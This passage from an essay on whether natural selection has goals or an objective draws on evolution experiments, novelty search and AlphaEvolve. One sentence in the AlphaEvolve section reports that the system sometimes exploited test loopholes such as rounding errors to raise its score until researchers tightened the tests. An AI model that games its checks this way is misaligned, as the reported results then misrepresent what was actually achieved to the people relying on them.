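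Godfrey-Smith warned in a 2009 book that thinking of evolution as a contest between agents is useful in some contexts but also "something of a trap". Dennett replied in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of that book. He had expected many examples of biologists misled by such thinking, and found none. He also mentions biologists who gain insight by thinking strategically about the arms race between transposons, which are pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, and the genetic elements that counter them.

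The arms race is good evidence for treating genes as agents, but it doesn't show that we should treat selection as one. Both sides are products of selection, so if selection were an agent, it would have to pursue their opposing goals at once.

Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that "Mother Nature's beliefs" explain nothing, because she simply does what she "desires" to do. We need beliefs to explain what people do because people can be mistaken. Someone who wants milk will walk to an empty fridge if he believes there is milk in it. Selection involves no such mistakes, because one variant simply leaves more offspring than another, without any estimate of which will leave more.

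The idea would also mislead a biologist in some cases. Someone who pictured a wise Mother Nature would expect mutation rates that help a lineage adapt in the long run, but in the simulations described earlier they usually evolved to a value too low for that. They would also wrongly expect her to keep the cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. Dennett could reply that Mother Nature is short-sighted and doesn't care about populations. But we know this only because we have already worked out which variants spread, so it gives us no new predictions. The idea is probably most useful as a reminder to ask what a trait is good for, which we can also ask about the organism or the gene.

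### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted a test for goals that didn't depend on anyone's beliefs or desires. He used the two signs described at the beginning, which he called plasticity (reaching the same end from many starting points) and persistence (correcting for disturbances). His main example was the human body, which keeps its blood at about 90% water however much a person drinks or sweats.

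A marble in a bowl seems to pass both tests, so Nagel added a requirement, taken from the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff, that the disturbance and the correction be separate and connected only by how the system is put together. Okasha calls this requirement somewhat obscure, but a thermostat illustrates it. When an open window cools the room, the thermostat turns on the boiler. If we cut the wire between the thermostat and the boiler, the window still cools the room, but the boiler no longer responds. The marble's disturbance and correction can't be separated in this way, because pushing it up the side is also what makes it roll back.

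A population under selection does fairly well on these tests, as the two-type example showed. We could even disable the mechanism by making offspring stop resembling their parents, and the population would no longer recover after a flood.

| | Thermostat | Hungry rat in a familiar maze | Population under selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the same end from different starting points | Yes | Yes | Often, if the environment stays the same |
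| Corrects for disturbances | Turns the boiler on or off | Finds another route | Only if the right variants survive or arise again |
| Has an inner state that represents the end | The temperature setting | Probably a memory of where the food is | No |

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks that evolution is often goal-directed to some degree. On his theory, a goal-directed thing moves within something larger that guides it. A bacterium swims up a chemical gradient towards food, and a lineage evolves in a direction set by its environment. Both tend to return to their course if something pushes them off it.

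Convergent evolution supports McShea's view. On the four largest Caribbean islands, anole lizards have repeatedly evolved much the same set of body types, including slender, short-legged lizards that live on twigs and long-legged ones that live low on tree trunks. Lineages also reach similar ends by different routes. A woodpecker gets grubs out of wood with its beak and tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. These cases show that some problems have only a few good solutions and that selection often produces one of them. But the anoles all started from similar ancestors, and many places have no animal that digs grubs out of wood. We also tend to pick the end after seeing which lineages reached it.

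Recovery after a disturbance is weaker evidence, because a population recovers only if its conditions do. Peter and Rosemary Grant measured finches for decades on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. A drought in 1977 left mostly large, hard seeds, and finches with deep beaks survived best. After heavy rains in 1983, small seeds became plentiful and selection favoured smaller beaks. The population had no beak size to which it kept returning. McShea could fairly reply that a bacterium also follows its food when the food moves. But then very little is required for something to have a goal in his sense, and some of those who have developed his theory accept that parts of inanimate nature have goals too.

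Selection has no foresight, so it can't have the kind of goal a person has when planning a journey. A person can walk away from a destination to reach a bridge, but selection can't take a population through a fitness valley to reach a higher peak. Lacking foresight doesn't rule out every kind of goal, because a thermostat has none either and still passes Nagel's tests for goal-directedness.

The last row of the table is more important. Okasha thinks attempts to define goals by outward behaviour alone have arguably failed, because the same behaviour fits many goals and because a system can have a goal it can't reach. For example, a salmon may be heading for its home stream even if the stream has dried up. He prefers to say that a goal-directed system has an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce its behaviour. By this standard a rat probably has a goal, but selection doesn't,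 because nothing in a population represents the mixture of types it is heading for.

But by the same standard, some products of selection may not have goals either. Okasha is unsure whether a tadpole's genes represent the frog it will become. Growing into a frog and finding a home stream work in quite different ways, and he suggests we may group them together only because both remind us of a person aiming at something.

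### What a heart is for

Organisms can also have purposes in a sense that doesn't require anything to represent a goal. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but it is for pumping. In the 1980s the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explained this difference by evolutionary history. Animals still have hearts because ancestral hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. The sound didn't contribute. On this "selected-effects" account, a trait's function is the effect that caused selection to favour it in the past.

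The account also explains how a trait can fail to perform its function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what ancestral hearts did. The sun warms the earth, but warming it is not the sun's function, because no process preserved the sun for its warmth. Veit takes this example from Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths.

One objection is that in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin, the physician William Harvey worked out what hearts do. Defenders can answer that Harvey discovered what the heart's function is, while the account concerns what makes it a function, just as people knew what water was like long before they knew it was H₂O.

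Frequency-dependent selection is a harder case because if a trait stops being useful once it is common, its past success may not explain why it is still there. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, argues that the account still works when the population settles at a stable point where each individual's trait is the best response to what the others do. Hamilton's wasps are like this, so we can say what their sex ratios are for. Okasha thinks populations that never settle are different. In side-blotched lizards, each throat colour keeps becoming common in turn, so it is less clear how past selection bears on why blue throats exist now.

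A function also differs from a goal. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. A behaviour can have both, and the two may differ, as the philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 using the example of some freshwater plankton. These plankton move up and down during the day to keep the light around them roughly constant, and experimenters can move them with lamps. Okasha corrects some of Wright's biology but agrees with his conclusion. The behaviour's goal is to keep the light constant, but it probably evolved because it keeps the plankton away from predators.

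### Selection of and selection for

The selected-effects account requires us to identify which effect of a trait caused selection to favour it. For this purpose, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished in 1984 between "selection of", which describes what a process leaves us with, and "selection for", which describes what caused that result. He illustrated the distinction with a toy in which balls fall through holes that get smaller from one level to the next. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* being small, because size determines which balls get through.

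The sickle-cell version of a gene spread because there was selection for protection against malaria. This was also selection of a gene that causes anaemia, although anaemia itself only does harm.

The earlier equations can't capture the distinction. Suppose one version of a gene gives hares thick, white fur, while all other hares have thin, brown fur. Half of the hares are white, and 60% of white hares survive the winter, compared with 40% of brown ones. The share of white hares then rises from 50% to 60%, and so does the share of thick-furred hares. In the Price equation, both traits have the same covariance with fitness, 0.05.

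An experiment can separate selection for a trait from selection of a trait. Suppose 60% of white hares with thick fur normally survive. If we dye some of them brown and only 40% survive, and we thin the fur of others and 60% still survive, there was selection for whiteness but only selection of thick fur.

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that selection can't make this distinction when two traits always occur together. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

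1. To explain a trait by selection, we must be able to say that selection favoured it and not some other trait that always accompanied it.
2. The two traits differ only in what would have happened if they had come apart.
3. Only a mind can take account of what never happens, unless there are laws of nature about which traits succeed.
4. Selection has no mind, and there are no such laws, because a trait that succeeds in one setting fails in another.

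They concluded that the theory of natural selection can't explain why organisms have the traits they do.

Sober replied, as did the philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, that causes can do what Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought only minds or laws could do. If a red brick breaks a window, its weight breaks the glass, not its colour, even if every brick in the world is red. Similarly, foxes find brown hares on snow because the colour makes them easy to see. This is true whether or not anyone considers what would happen to a white hare with thin fur. The reply seems right, and if so, the argument fails at its third step.

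The philosopher John Wilkins, in *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010), also rejects their conclusion, but goes further, denying any observer-independent difference between selection of and selection for. He argues that every physical difference may contribute something to success, and that biologists rarely have enough information to say which ones matter. The lack of information is a good reason for caution, but it only shows that the cause is hard to find. Wilkins allows that the Grants may have enough information in their work on finches. The finches that survived the 1977 drought had deeper and wider beaks than average, but deep beaks are usually wide. When the Grants and their colleagues separated the two traits statistically, selection appeared to have favoured deep beaks and worked against wide ones.

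Even an experiment can't distinguish between some descriptions of a trait's function. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its ancestors' ponds were mostly flies. Millikan thinks the frog's visual system has the function of detecting food, while Neander thinks its function is to detect small, dark, moving things. They agree that ancestral frogs responded to the dark moving shape and benefited from the food. Both are part of one causal chain, and we can't use the theory of selection to decide which part to call the function.

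### Do organisms pursue fitness?

The frog will also snap at a small black pellet that an experimenter moves past it. In the early 1990s, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides generalised from such behaviour, arguing that organisms execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness. Selection gave our ancestors particular desires and reactions because these led to more descendants at the time. We still have those desires and reactions, whether or not they lead to more descendants now.

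Their view explains why people like sugar. In the past, sweetness was a sign of ripe fruit or honey, which provided often scarce energy. The same taste now leads people to eat sweets that damage their health. If people were trying to maximise their fitness, their taste for sweets should have weakened once they learned about the damage.

Contraception is a more direct test. Sexual desire evolved because sex produced children, but people who understand how children are conceived still take steps to avoid conceiving when they have sex. Sperm banks provide the opposite test. A man could have dozens of children through one without raising any, yet most men never consider donating, and many clinics pay their donors.

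Many behavioural ecologists think this view understates how flexibly organisms respond to circumstances. Hamilton's wasps, which adjust their proportion of sons, are one example, and Seychelles warblers are a stronger one. Warbler daughters often stay to help raise later young, which benefits the parents where insects are plentiful but not where food is short. In 1997 Jan Komdeur and colleagues reported that pairs in poor territories produced mostly sons, but switched to mostly daughters after being moved to rich territories.

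Tooby and Cosmides can accept all of this, because an adaptation can be a rule that gives different responses to different cues. Even behaviour that looks carefully planned may come from such a rule. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which take detours to reach their prey even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments show that they choose each turn according to whether they can see horizontal lines.

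So the two views predict the same behaviour until the cues become unreliable, and researchers need such a case to tell the views apart. Mayflies provide one when they lay their eggs on asphalt roads, which reflect polarised light much as water does. They do this because they look for polarised light, rather than for water as they would if they pursued fitness.

Contraception might not reduce people's reproductive success in the long run, because parents with few children can invest more in each and could eventually have more descendants. Anna Goodman and colleagues tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. People with smaller families had children and grandchildren who did better at school and earned more, but they didn't end up with more descendants, and often had fewer.

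Daniel Pérusse reported in 1993 that high-status men in Quebec had no more children than other men. But he estimated from the men's sexual histories that, without contraception, those of high status would probably have had considerably more. His study suggests that people pursue status and sex rather than trying to have as many children as possible. That pursuit would once have left high-status men with more children, and they continue it even though contraception has broken the link.

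## What experiments with evolving populations show

Bacteria and yeast survive freezing, so a biologist can let a population evolve for years, then thaw its ancestors and grow the two together, which is impossible with the people in the Swedish study and their great-grandparents. Such competitions test directly whether repeatedly outcompeting contemporary rivals adds up to overall improvement.

### Lenski's bacteria

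The longest experiment of this kind began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Fink and Manhart report that every day the team moves 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings. The team also stores a sample of each population every 500 generations. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the populations had reached 73,500 generations when the Covid pandemic forced the team to freeze them. They have since started growing again, and in 2022 the experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas.

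The researchers measure fitness by mixing evolved bacteria with the ancestor in equal parts, letting them grow together for a day and counting both. Fitness here is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the ancestor's. If the ancestor doubles five times and the evolved bacteria double seven times, the evolved bacteria have a fitness of 1.4.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, followed the fitness of all 12 populations over 50,000 generations. It rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A curve like this might be approaching a ceiling, as a hyperbola does, or it might follow a power law, which slows down but never stops:

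w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. With a = 0.095 and b = 0.005, close to the values that fit the data, fitness is 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.45 after 10,000 and 1.69 after 50,000. It would be only about 2.25 after a million.

The power law fitted better than the hyperbola. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* adds that the power law accurately predicted later fitness when the researchers fitted it to only the earlier data. Lenski's group then ran more than 1,100 new competitions to cover another 10,000 generations, and the power law fitted better again. This would have surprised biologists early in the experiment. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* suggests that they might have expected the bacteria to reach the best possible fitness within a few thousand generations.

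Wiser and colleagues conclude that mean fitness appears to increase without bound. No experiment can establish that, and the increase must eventually stop because bacteria can't divide infinitely fast. But the curve rises so slowly that the populations could follow it for a very long time before they reached a physical limit.

The cause of the slowdown is less certain than the trend. Wiser and colleagues derive the power law by assuming that lineages with different beneficial mutations compete with each other, and that a beneficial mutation helps a fit bacterium less than an unfit one. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) cautions that a slowing curve alone can hardly distinguish between explanations, including some in which mutations don't affect one another's benefits.

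The improvement is also easy to misread. *The stagnation paradox* quotes a Wikipedia article reporting that after 20,000 generations the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor. The source for this claim, however, found that evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each has a flask to itself. The evolved cells are larger, so a lower count doesn't mean slower growth. But a fitness of 1.69 measures performance against one particular rival, not how many bacteria the flask can support.

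Later bacteria could also score higher against the ancestor and still lose to some of the stages in between. Arjan de Visser and Lenski tested this in 2002 with one of the 12 populations. They took 21 samples, one from every thousandth generation up to 20,000, and competed each sample three times against each of five marked clones (sets of cells descended from a single cell) from different stages. The results of these 315 competitions agreed well with predictions based on each competitor's separate score against the ancestor. So in this population, selection was raising a quantity that ranks past and present types on one scale.

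That is the best experimental evidence that selection can have an objective, but two other findings limit what it shows. The medium has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to use it after about 31,000 generations. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted that population from frozen samples, only bacteria from its later stages evolved the ability again, so earlier mutations had probably made it possible. The other 11 populations have become steadily better at growing on glucose but have never evolved the ability to use citrate, so steady improvement doesn't mean that a population finds the best design available.

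In 2017 Benjamin Good and colleagues reported that in at least nine of the 12 populations, two lineages had coexisted for thousands of generations. If one had simply been fitter, it would have replaced the other. So even in a flask with one main food, fitness came to depend partly on which other types were present.

### Yeast that lost to its ancestor

In a very similar experiment, Gregory Lang's group let about 600 populations of baker's yeast evolve for 1,000 generations in a rich sugar medium, diluting each population about a thousandfold every day. To the researchers' surprise, a clone from generation 1,000 of one population lost to the ancestor in competition. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) worked out why in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*.

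Researchers thawed an early clone from generation 0, an intermediate clone from generation 335 and a late clone from generation 1,000, and competed them in pairs for 50 generations. The intermediate clone had a 3.8% advantage over the early one, and the late clone had a 1.2% advantage over the intermediate one. But the late clone often lost to the early one, although it would have had an advantage of about 5% if the two advantages added up. The outcome depended on how common each clone was at the start.

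The explanation involves a virus that lives inside yeast cells, where it makes a toxin that kills other yeast and makes its host immune to that toxin. The early clone produced the toxin and was immune to it. The intermediate clone was still immune but had stopped making the toxin, and the late clone had lost its immunity as well. When the researchers removed the virus from the early clone, the late clone beat it by 4.3%, whatever the starting proportions.

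Each yeast cell contains about a hundred virus particles, and those with a damaged toxin gene outcompete intact ones. The yeast therefore lost the toxin even though the loss didn't help it. Meanwhile, mutations in the yeast's own genes made it better at growing in the medium. Once no cell made the toxin, immunity to it was useless, and Buskirk and colleagues suspect that competition among the viruses then removed immunity too. Killing ability weakened or disappeared in about half of the 142 comparable populations, and about a tenth of them lost immunity as well. But the researchers demonstrated the full reversal, from early to intermediate to late, in only one population.

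In *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the work, Greig and Ono (2021) conclude that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That is true if we measure fitness against the early clone, but the late clone did well against its actual competitors, which made no toxin.

The yeast also didn't evolve in a circle. The early clone wins only if there are enough of its cells to poison the surroundings. A single early cell in a population of late ones would lose, so selection couldn't take the population back to where it started. The proof that no score can rise all the way round a circle of victories therefore doesn't apply, and some quantity may have risen at every takeover. But the fact that each type beat the one before it doesn't imply that the last type would beat the first.

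Earlier evidence for such a reversal is doubtful. *Hunger Artists* describes experiments by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams in which successive yeast clones seemed to beat one another without forming a consistent ranking. Buskirk and colleagues object that the experiments were too short for the four complete takeovers that Paquin and Adams reported in 245 generations. Even a mutation with a 30% advantage, about the strongest known under those conditions, would need roughly 150 generations to take over a population of four billion. The clones were probably contemporaries rather than ancestors and descendants.

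### Three strains in a circle

Organisms living at the same time can beat one another in a circle. *Spatial structure* explains the best-known bacterial case. Some strains of *E. coli* make colicins, proteins that kill other strains. Making them uses up resources, and many producers have to burst to release them. Producers kill sensitive bacteria. Resistant bacteria survive the toxin and beat the producers because they don't spend resources making it. But resistance slows growth, so sensitive bacteria outgrow resistant ones when there is no toxin.

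In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew all three types together for about a week, transferring them to fresh medium every day. On some plates they preserved the pattern of the colonies at each transfer, so that bacteria competed only with their neighbours. All three types survived on these plates, where patches of each type spread into one of the other types and lost ground to the other. In shaken flasks, and on plates where the researchers scrambled the pattern, the producers wiped out the sensitive bacteria. The resistant bacteria, which the sensitive ones would have outcompeted, then replaced the producers.

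So a population doesn't keep cycling just because each type beats one rival and loses to another. The losing type must also survive somewhere until the type it beats becomes common. Kerr's group chose the three strains and put them together, so the experiment shows what selection does with an existing circle of this kind, but not how often one evolves. The side-blotched lizards, whose throat colours take turns being common in the wild, are better evidence on that point.

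When three competitors form a circle, each beating one rival and losing to the other, being better at winning contests can be a disadvantage. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains* describes three *E. coli* strains that researchers engineered so that red kills green, green kills blue and blue kills red. Each strain makes a different toxin, and the strain with the weakest one came to dominate. If red kills green too quickly, no green is left to stop blue from killing red, so red does better with a weaker toxin.

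### Winners that ruin their populations

Sometimes the types do have a clear ranking, but the population does worse when the top type wins. The clearest experiments use the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes how tens of thousands of starving cells gather to build a fruiting body, in which a small minority become tough spores. Most of the others die. Some mutants, called cheaters, make few spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

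In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer put mixtures of cheaters and normal cells through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. Cheaters increased from low numbers, and some of the populations then crashed. In some cases the cheaters disappeared and the normal cells recovered, and in others the whole population died out.

A calculation with invented figures shows how the success of cheaters can destroy a population. Suppose a normal cell has a 10% chance of becoming a spore when there are no cheaters, that this chance falls in proportion to the share of cheaters, and that a cheater is always twice as likely as a normal cell to become a spore. If cheaters start at 1% of the population, they make up 91% after ten rounds, and 1.7% of all cells survive starvation. After 14 rounds they make up 99.4%, and 0.12% survive. The population must then grow more than 800-fold before the next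 famine to regain its size. As in the prisoner's dilemma, cheaters are fitter than their rivals in every round, here by a factor of two, while mean fitness falls. The difference is that here the fall can wipe out the population.

Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, found something similar among strains that all make spores well on their own. They mixed nine strains from distant places in all 36 possible pairs. In most mixtures each strain harmed the other, total spore production fell, and some populations went extinct. Which strain won depended mainly on how each responded to being mixed, and much less on how many spores each made alone.

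Yet the victories among the Myxococcus strains formed a nearly perfect ranking, with hardly any circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. One could therefore give each strain a score for winning and say that selection in these mixtures favours higher scores. But the score wouldn't measure anything good for the population, so a consistent ranking of types doesn't show that selection among them benefits the population.

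Cheaters may lose their advantage if the population survives them. *The Limits of Our Explanation* reports that continued exploitation led to the evolution of a cooperating strain that suppresses cheaters, probably by producing a substance that inhibits them.

### Selecting whole cages of hens

A variant can spread by harming its neighbours, so it should matter whether selection favours the best individuals or the best groups. Breeders can test this directly in farm animals because they can select either. A hen caged with others may lay many eggs partly because she bullies her cagemates. A breeder who breeds only from the best individual layers may therefore select for bullying too.

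*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports a programme that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. William Muir housed the daughters of each cock together in a cage, and kept or rejected each whole family based on how its cage performed. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
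|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival in the year | 169 days | 348 days |
| Chance that a living hen lays on a given day | 52% | 68% |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cages | 91 | 237 |

Most of the change in survival had happened by the third generation. Longer life accounts for roughly 90 of the 146 extra eggs, because hens that survived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs each at the old laying rate. Faster laying accounts for the rest.

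Muir also kept an unselected line, but in cages with one bird each. In generation 6 its mortality was 9.1%, about the same as that of the selected hens in groups, which shows that selection had removed nearly all the extra danger of living together. But Muir had no unselected hens in group cages at the same time, so better housing or feed might explain some of the improvement over the years. Craig and Muir (1996) added that comparison, testing the selected line, the unselected line and a commercial strain in both single cages and cages of 12. In the group cages the selected hens survived best and the commercial hens, which breeders had selected for individual performance, survived worst.

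Muir's hens shared cages with their sisters and half-sisters, so a hen who spared her cagemates was sparing relatives, and his result fits Hamilton's rule as well as it fits selection between groups. But group selection can also work when a group's members are not close relatives. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes Michael Wade's experiments with flour beetles, in which he formed groups at random and selected for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups changed population size in both directions, while selecting individuals had no effect.

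Muir decided that eggs and survival mattered, and he made whole cages of hens compete. Myxococcus cells in a mixed population compete as individual cells, and no breeder discards the mixtures that make few spores. His experiment shows that selection can improve a group quickly if something makes groups succeed or fail as units, but not that nature improves populations the way he did.

### Evolution with a written objective

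Computer programmers have more control over selection than breeders do, because they can write the whole objective. An evolutionary algorithm generates variants of a design, scores each one with a formula called the fitness function, and copies the best with small random changes. Unlike in nature, an objective exists before the process starts.

In Avida, short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Wiser (2015) found that fitness in both the simplest and the most complex Avida environments followed the same power law as in Lenski's bacteria. This suggests that slow, continuing improvement isn't unique to *E. coli*. However, a programmer still decides what the environment rewards.

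Writing down an objective doesn't guarantee that evolution will reach it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious score is how close the robot is to the exit when its time runs out. But if the maze has a dead end right next to the exit, a robot that drives into it scores better than one that starts on the long way round. Evolution then gets stuck in the dead end, a local peak of the score.

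Lehman and Stanley tried ignoring the exit and rewarding robots for ending up somewhere new. They took a robot's final position, found the *k* nearest final positions in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots, and averaged the distances:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

A robot that stops where many others have stopped scores close to zero. Control runs used the same algorithm with random scores. The number of runs that solved the maze was as follows.

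| | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing at random. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while rewarding closeness needed 56,000. Lehman and Stanley found a similar advantage when they evolved two-legged robots to walk. Over 50 runs, robots evolved with novelty search walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots evolved by rewarding distance.

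The bottom row of the table, where two outer walls are missing, helps explain why novelty search works in the closed maze. Without those walls, a robot can always end up somewhere new by wandering off across the empty space, and it learns nothing about mazes by doing so. In the closed maze, robots soon run out of easy new places and can only do something different by getting round more corners, so novelty is a good guide to skill.

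### The critics' reply

The walls guide the search, and so does the experimenters' choice of what counts as a difference between two robots. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by their final positions, which builds in useful knowledge about the problem because the task is to reach a place. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

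Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, studied this choice in a setting simple enough to analyse. A point starts in one corner of a 100 by 100 grid and must reach the opposite corner by small random steps. Novelty search took about 63,000 trials when it treated every square as different. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to finish, so the goal is equally easy to reach from a square and from its mirror image. When they counted mirror images as the same, the search took only 27,000 trials.

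They then folded the grid along the other diagonal, which reduces the number of different behaviours by the same amount, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. This fold puts the finishing corner on top of the starting corner, so a point that reaches its target counts as still being at the start.

Their general conclusion is that a good description groups together designs whose descendants have similar chances of success. But knowing those chances would require already knowing most of the solution. They add that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the original problem, and that novelty search depends on prior knowledge much as other methods do. Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, accept that the choice of description is critical and note that people usually design it by hand. Cuccu and Gomez, in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*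 (2011), found that on a task with a much larger range of possible solutions, rewarding novelty alone had no advantage over rewarding success. Rewarding novelty did help when they used it to keep the population varied while still rewarding success.

The critics seem right that novelty search has an objective. It maximises a quantity that a programmer defined, and the programmer stops it when a robot reaches the exit. Lehman and Stanley claim less than their title suggests, since they warn readers against concluding that novelty search is simply better. But they present natural evolution as another search with no final objective, which succeeds by continually producing new forms.

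The comparison with nature is weaker than the maze results. A robot gets a high score for falling over in a new way, but natural selection doesn't favour novelty as such, and an animal that falls over may be eaten. Rare types sometimes have an advantage in nature, as with the lizards' throat colours, but only because being rare helps them reproduce. In both the maze and nature, a step towards the eventual solution may look like a step backwards at the time.

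### AlphaEvolve and the return of the score

Recent successes in evolution on computers have come mostly from systems with an explicit score. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs. A language model reads some of the best programs found so far and proposes changes, an automatic test scores each new program, and the system stores promising ones for later rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, from 1969. DeepMind reported that, on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

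A score is better suited to these problems than to the hard maze. A method with 48 multiplications is better than one with 49, whatever other methods exist, and a computer can check it exactly. In many of the problems, a slightly better program is also often a useful step towards a much better one.

AlphaEvolve also keeps more than just the highest scorers. It divides its programs into separate populations and preserves different kinds of solution, so that one early success can't crowd out the rest. ShinkaEvolve, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released later in 2025, rejects new programs that are too similar to the ones it already has. Both systems are close to what Cuccu and Gomez recommended, and to Lehman and Stanley's own suggestion of rewarding novelty and success together.

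A program can raise a written score without doing what the programmer wanted. Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025 and found that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the tests, such as rounding errors, until the researchers tightened the tests. In those cases AlphaEvolve still succeeded in optimising the score as written.

It is also unclear how much of this success is due to selection. Mutations in Lenski's flasks arise without regard to whether they will help, but a language model trained on a great deal of mathematics and computer code suggests changes that are much better than random ones. DeepMind did find that results got worse when the model kept modifying the original program instead of building on earlier successes. So accumulating improvements matters, but an unknown share of the rest comes from the model's knowledge.

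### Which conditions matter, and how to test them

Lenski's bacteria improved overall and Lang's yeast didn't, even though both lived in an unchanging medium with a similar daily dilution, so a constant environment doesn't explain the difference. The yeast had a weapon whose value depended on which other types were present. In general, successive wins add up to overall improvement if a type's advantage is roughly the same against every rival, as it was in the bacteria that de Visser and Lenski tested. On a computer, a fixed score guarantees this.

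Even then, whether the population benefits depends on how the winners outcompete the others, as with Lewontin's insects. Muir's hens improved as groups because he made the groups compete. A fixed score is also of little use if designs must score worse before they can reach the best one, as in the hard maze.

Most evolution experiments can't show which of these conditions held, because they compare evolved populations only with the original ancestor. A better design would compete every frozen clone against every other. For example, 11 clones from a yeast population, one from every hundredth generation between 0 and 1,000, form 55 pairs. Testing each pair at three starting proportions, with three repeats of each, takes 495 competitions. A laboratory could do this for dozens of populations with robots like those Lang's group already uses.

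If the later clone nearly always won, and by about the margin expected from the separate steps, the population would have been moving up a single scale. If early clones won only when they started out common, the population would be like the yeast with the killer virus. If an early clone could invade a later population from a single cell, the clones would form a true circle, and no score could have risen at every step. Growing each clone alone would also show whether the population had benefited from the clones that won.

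The dispute over novelty search needs a different test, in which one group of researchers chooses how to describe behaviour before anyone has solved the task, and another compares novelty, success and a mixture of the two on many such tasks. That would show how often people can pick a good description without already knowing the answer. For AlphaEvolve, researchers could give the same language model the same number of attempts under several rules for choosing which programs to build on, including a random choice. If choosing at random did nearly as well as choosing by score, the improvement would have come mainly from the model's suggestions and little from selection.

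## Does selection explain individuals or only populations?

Philosophers of biology have argued over a similar division of credit since 1984, when Elliott Sober published *The Nature of Selection*. Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. Sam could already read at that level before he was admitted, and to explain that we would have to talk about his parents and teachers.

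Sober thinks natural selection is like the admission rule. If foxes catch brown hares more often than white ones, selection explains why most hares on a snowy mountain are white. But any particular hare is white because it inherited a certain gene and grew up normally, and the foxes didn't give it that gene. Sober used this point to distinguish Darwin from Lamarck, as Lewontin had done a year earlier. In Lamarck's theory, giraffes as a group get longer necks because individual giraffes stretch theirs, whereas in Darwin's the group can change while the individuals stay as they are. In the two-type population, for example, average fitness rose although no organism was better than its ancestors.

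Philosophers call Sober's conclusion the negative view. The opposing positive view holds that past selection for a trait can help explain why a later individual has it. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) uses a chameleon to show what explanation we would lose if Sober were right. A biologist might know exactly how a chameleon grows its sticky tongue and gripping claws, and still be amazed when it hatches, climbs a tree and catches an insect. Development explains how each part forms, but not why the parts suit the animal's environment. Selection is the obvious explanation, yet on the negative view it can't explain why this chameleon is so well adapted.

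### Cumulative selection

Karen Neander replied in 1988 that Sober had overlooked the most important feature of selection, which is that it happens repeatedly. In cumulative selection, each round of variation and selection starts from the survivors of the last. Selection therefore affects which variants can arise next, as well as which ones spread.

Suppose that in a population of a million, a trait requires two mutations, A and then B, each of which happens once in a million births. While only one organism carries A, we should expect B to arise among its offspring about once in a million generations. If A is useful by itself and selection spreads it to the whole population, B will arise in a carrier of A about once every generation. Selection has made the combination a million times more likely to appear, without changing how often either mutation happens.

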